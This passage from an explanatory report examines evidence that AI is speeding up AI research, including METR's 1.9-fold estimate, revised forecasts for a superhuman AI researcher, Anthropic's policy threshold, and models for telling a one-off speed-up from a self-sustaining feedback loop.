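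*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on something closer to complete research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

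Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and companies have since released stronger models. But the result fits the expected order of automation, with coding first and research judgement last. It also matches METR's conclusion, as McCandlish summarises it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In the AI Futures Model's terms, coding labour has risen a lot, while research taste still comes mostly from people.

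Benchmarks are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. In METR's own capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How forecasters reacted

METR's report changed some forecasts by more than a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The team's earliest previous forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had hardly changed the team's forecasts.

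They took 1.7 as the progress multiplier from AI. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The authors then tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
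| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date, partly because it includes further speed-ups from automation. It also keeps only the few simulations in which AI had already become that useful by November. The model gave this observation less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the observation could be wrong, and this method assumes that the observation is right. If METR's figure were 1.3 instead of 1.9, the multiplier from AI would be about 1.2 and the method would keep different simulations.

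Lifland and colleagues also tried adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. This moved the predicted dates noticeably later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most runs that match 1.7 alone. They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

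The methods in the table are not independent, because most use data from Anthropic and several use the same recent rise in benchmark scores. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people overreacted to METR's report and should have updated months earlier. He also describes a podcast in which Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff appears in several of the models, warned of very rapid progress soon and called for a pause.

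The report also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's July 2026 version sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

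On the benchmark figures alone, it is unclear whether progress has reached the threshold of 2, because the central estimate is 1.9 and the confidence interval extends well to either side. The policy's test may also be harder to pass than these figures suggest, because it compares progress with the *fastest* earlier rate, whereas METR compares it with the trend over a whole period.

### What a 1.8-fold pace implies for the loop

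In the steady-growth formula, feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − gain), so a pace of 1.8 implies a loop gain of 0.44, less than half the self-sustaining threshold of 1. This gain is between Naam's September estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 and the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. With 80% of the increase due to AI, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a gain between 0.19 and 0.62.

The formula applies to software progress, but the 1.8 also includes progress from larger training runs. If larger training runs account for a third of progress, software progress is 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the gain rises to 0.55.

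The formula also assumes that growth has settled at a steady rate, which it probably hasn't. Suppose the feedback began from zero in October 2025 with a constant gain, λ is 1, and outside inputs grow as fast as OpenAI's staff did from 2022 to 2025. For progress to reach 1.8 times its old pace after a year, the gain would have to be 0.78. Progress would still be speeding up at that point, and would eventually settle at about 4.5 times the old pace.

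The same measurement could therefore come from a modest loop that has finished building up or from a strong one that started recently. Neither is self-sustaining, but a small further rise in ε or r would make the strong one self-sustaining.

### Why a one-off speed-up would look the same

The figures also fit a loop gain of zero. Suppose a new AI tool tripled effective research effort in October 2025 and then never improved. Under the same assumptions, software progress would immediately run three times as fast. As ideas got harder to find, the pace would fall to 1.4 times the old rate by October 2026. The average over the year would be 1.9 times, the same as METR's estimate. A single trend line fitted to the year's scores would not show the decline.

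A jump in model size could have a similar effect. Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's Opus models, and Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend. The later Opus 4.7 was only about one point above that trend. Without a jump of 5.8 points, the year's gain falls from 29 points to about 23, which is 1.5 times the earlier rate. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. METR argues that a jump isn't the whole explanation, but it may explain a good part of the 1.9-fold increase.

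Later readings could distinguish these possibilities, because each possibility leads from the same pace today to a different pace next year. The table starts every case at 1.8 and assumes AECI would rise by 15 points a year without AI. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| What is happening | Loop gain | Pace after one year | AECI gain in six months | AECI gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
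| One-off speed-up, now fading | 0 | 1.2 times | 12 points | 22 points |
| Feedback that has settled | 0.44 | 1.8 times | 14 points | 27 points |
| Feedback still building up | 0.78 | 2.7 times | 15 points | 34 points |
| Self-sustaining feedback | 1.1 | 5.6 times | 18 points | 49 points |

Six months is too short to tell most of these apart. dprkay notes that two of Anthropic's unreleased models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same date, about as much as neighbouring rows differ after six months. After a year, neighbouring rows differ by several points. But by then self-sustaining feedback would have made progress more than five times as fast, so waiting for clear evidence from AECI alone would be risky.

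An alternative is to split up the past year. If AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, a fading one-off speed-up can't explain the increase. Under the table's assumptions, a constant loop gain of 0.87 would produce it. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, the gain needed is about 1.04, just above the threshold. These calculations are fragile because they take two uncertain estimates as exact, and because a second one-off boost during the summer would produce the same increase.

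Repeated estimates of the labour multiplier would help because, as Cotra argues, AI has to keep making researchers more productive to maintain a faster pace. If gains in staff productivity levelled off and progress slowed a few months later, that would point to a one-off speed-up. If progress stayed fast instead, something other than AI would probably be sustaining it. The polls used for these estimates would need consistent questions and the same respondents each time.

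Data from other developers would show whether Anthropic was mostly catching up. A catch-up should end once a company reaches the frontier, whereas feedback from AI should also speed up its competitors as they automate their own research. If METR's figure for all developers' models stays at 1.4 and Epoch AI's figure for the public frontier stays at 14 points a year as companies release their 2026 models, an industry-wide feedback loop becomes less plausible.

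OpenAI has proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has not yet been fine-tuned. A long series of perplexity readings would depend less on which benchmarks a company chooses and would cover years before AI helped much with research. But it would miss improvements from fine-tuning and tool use, which may account for much of the recent progress on coding and research tasks.
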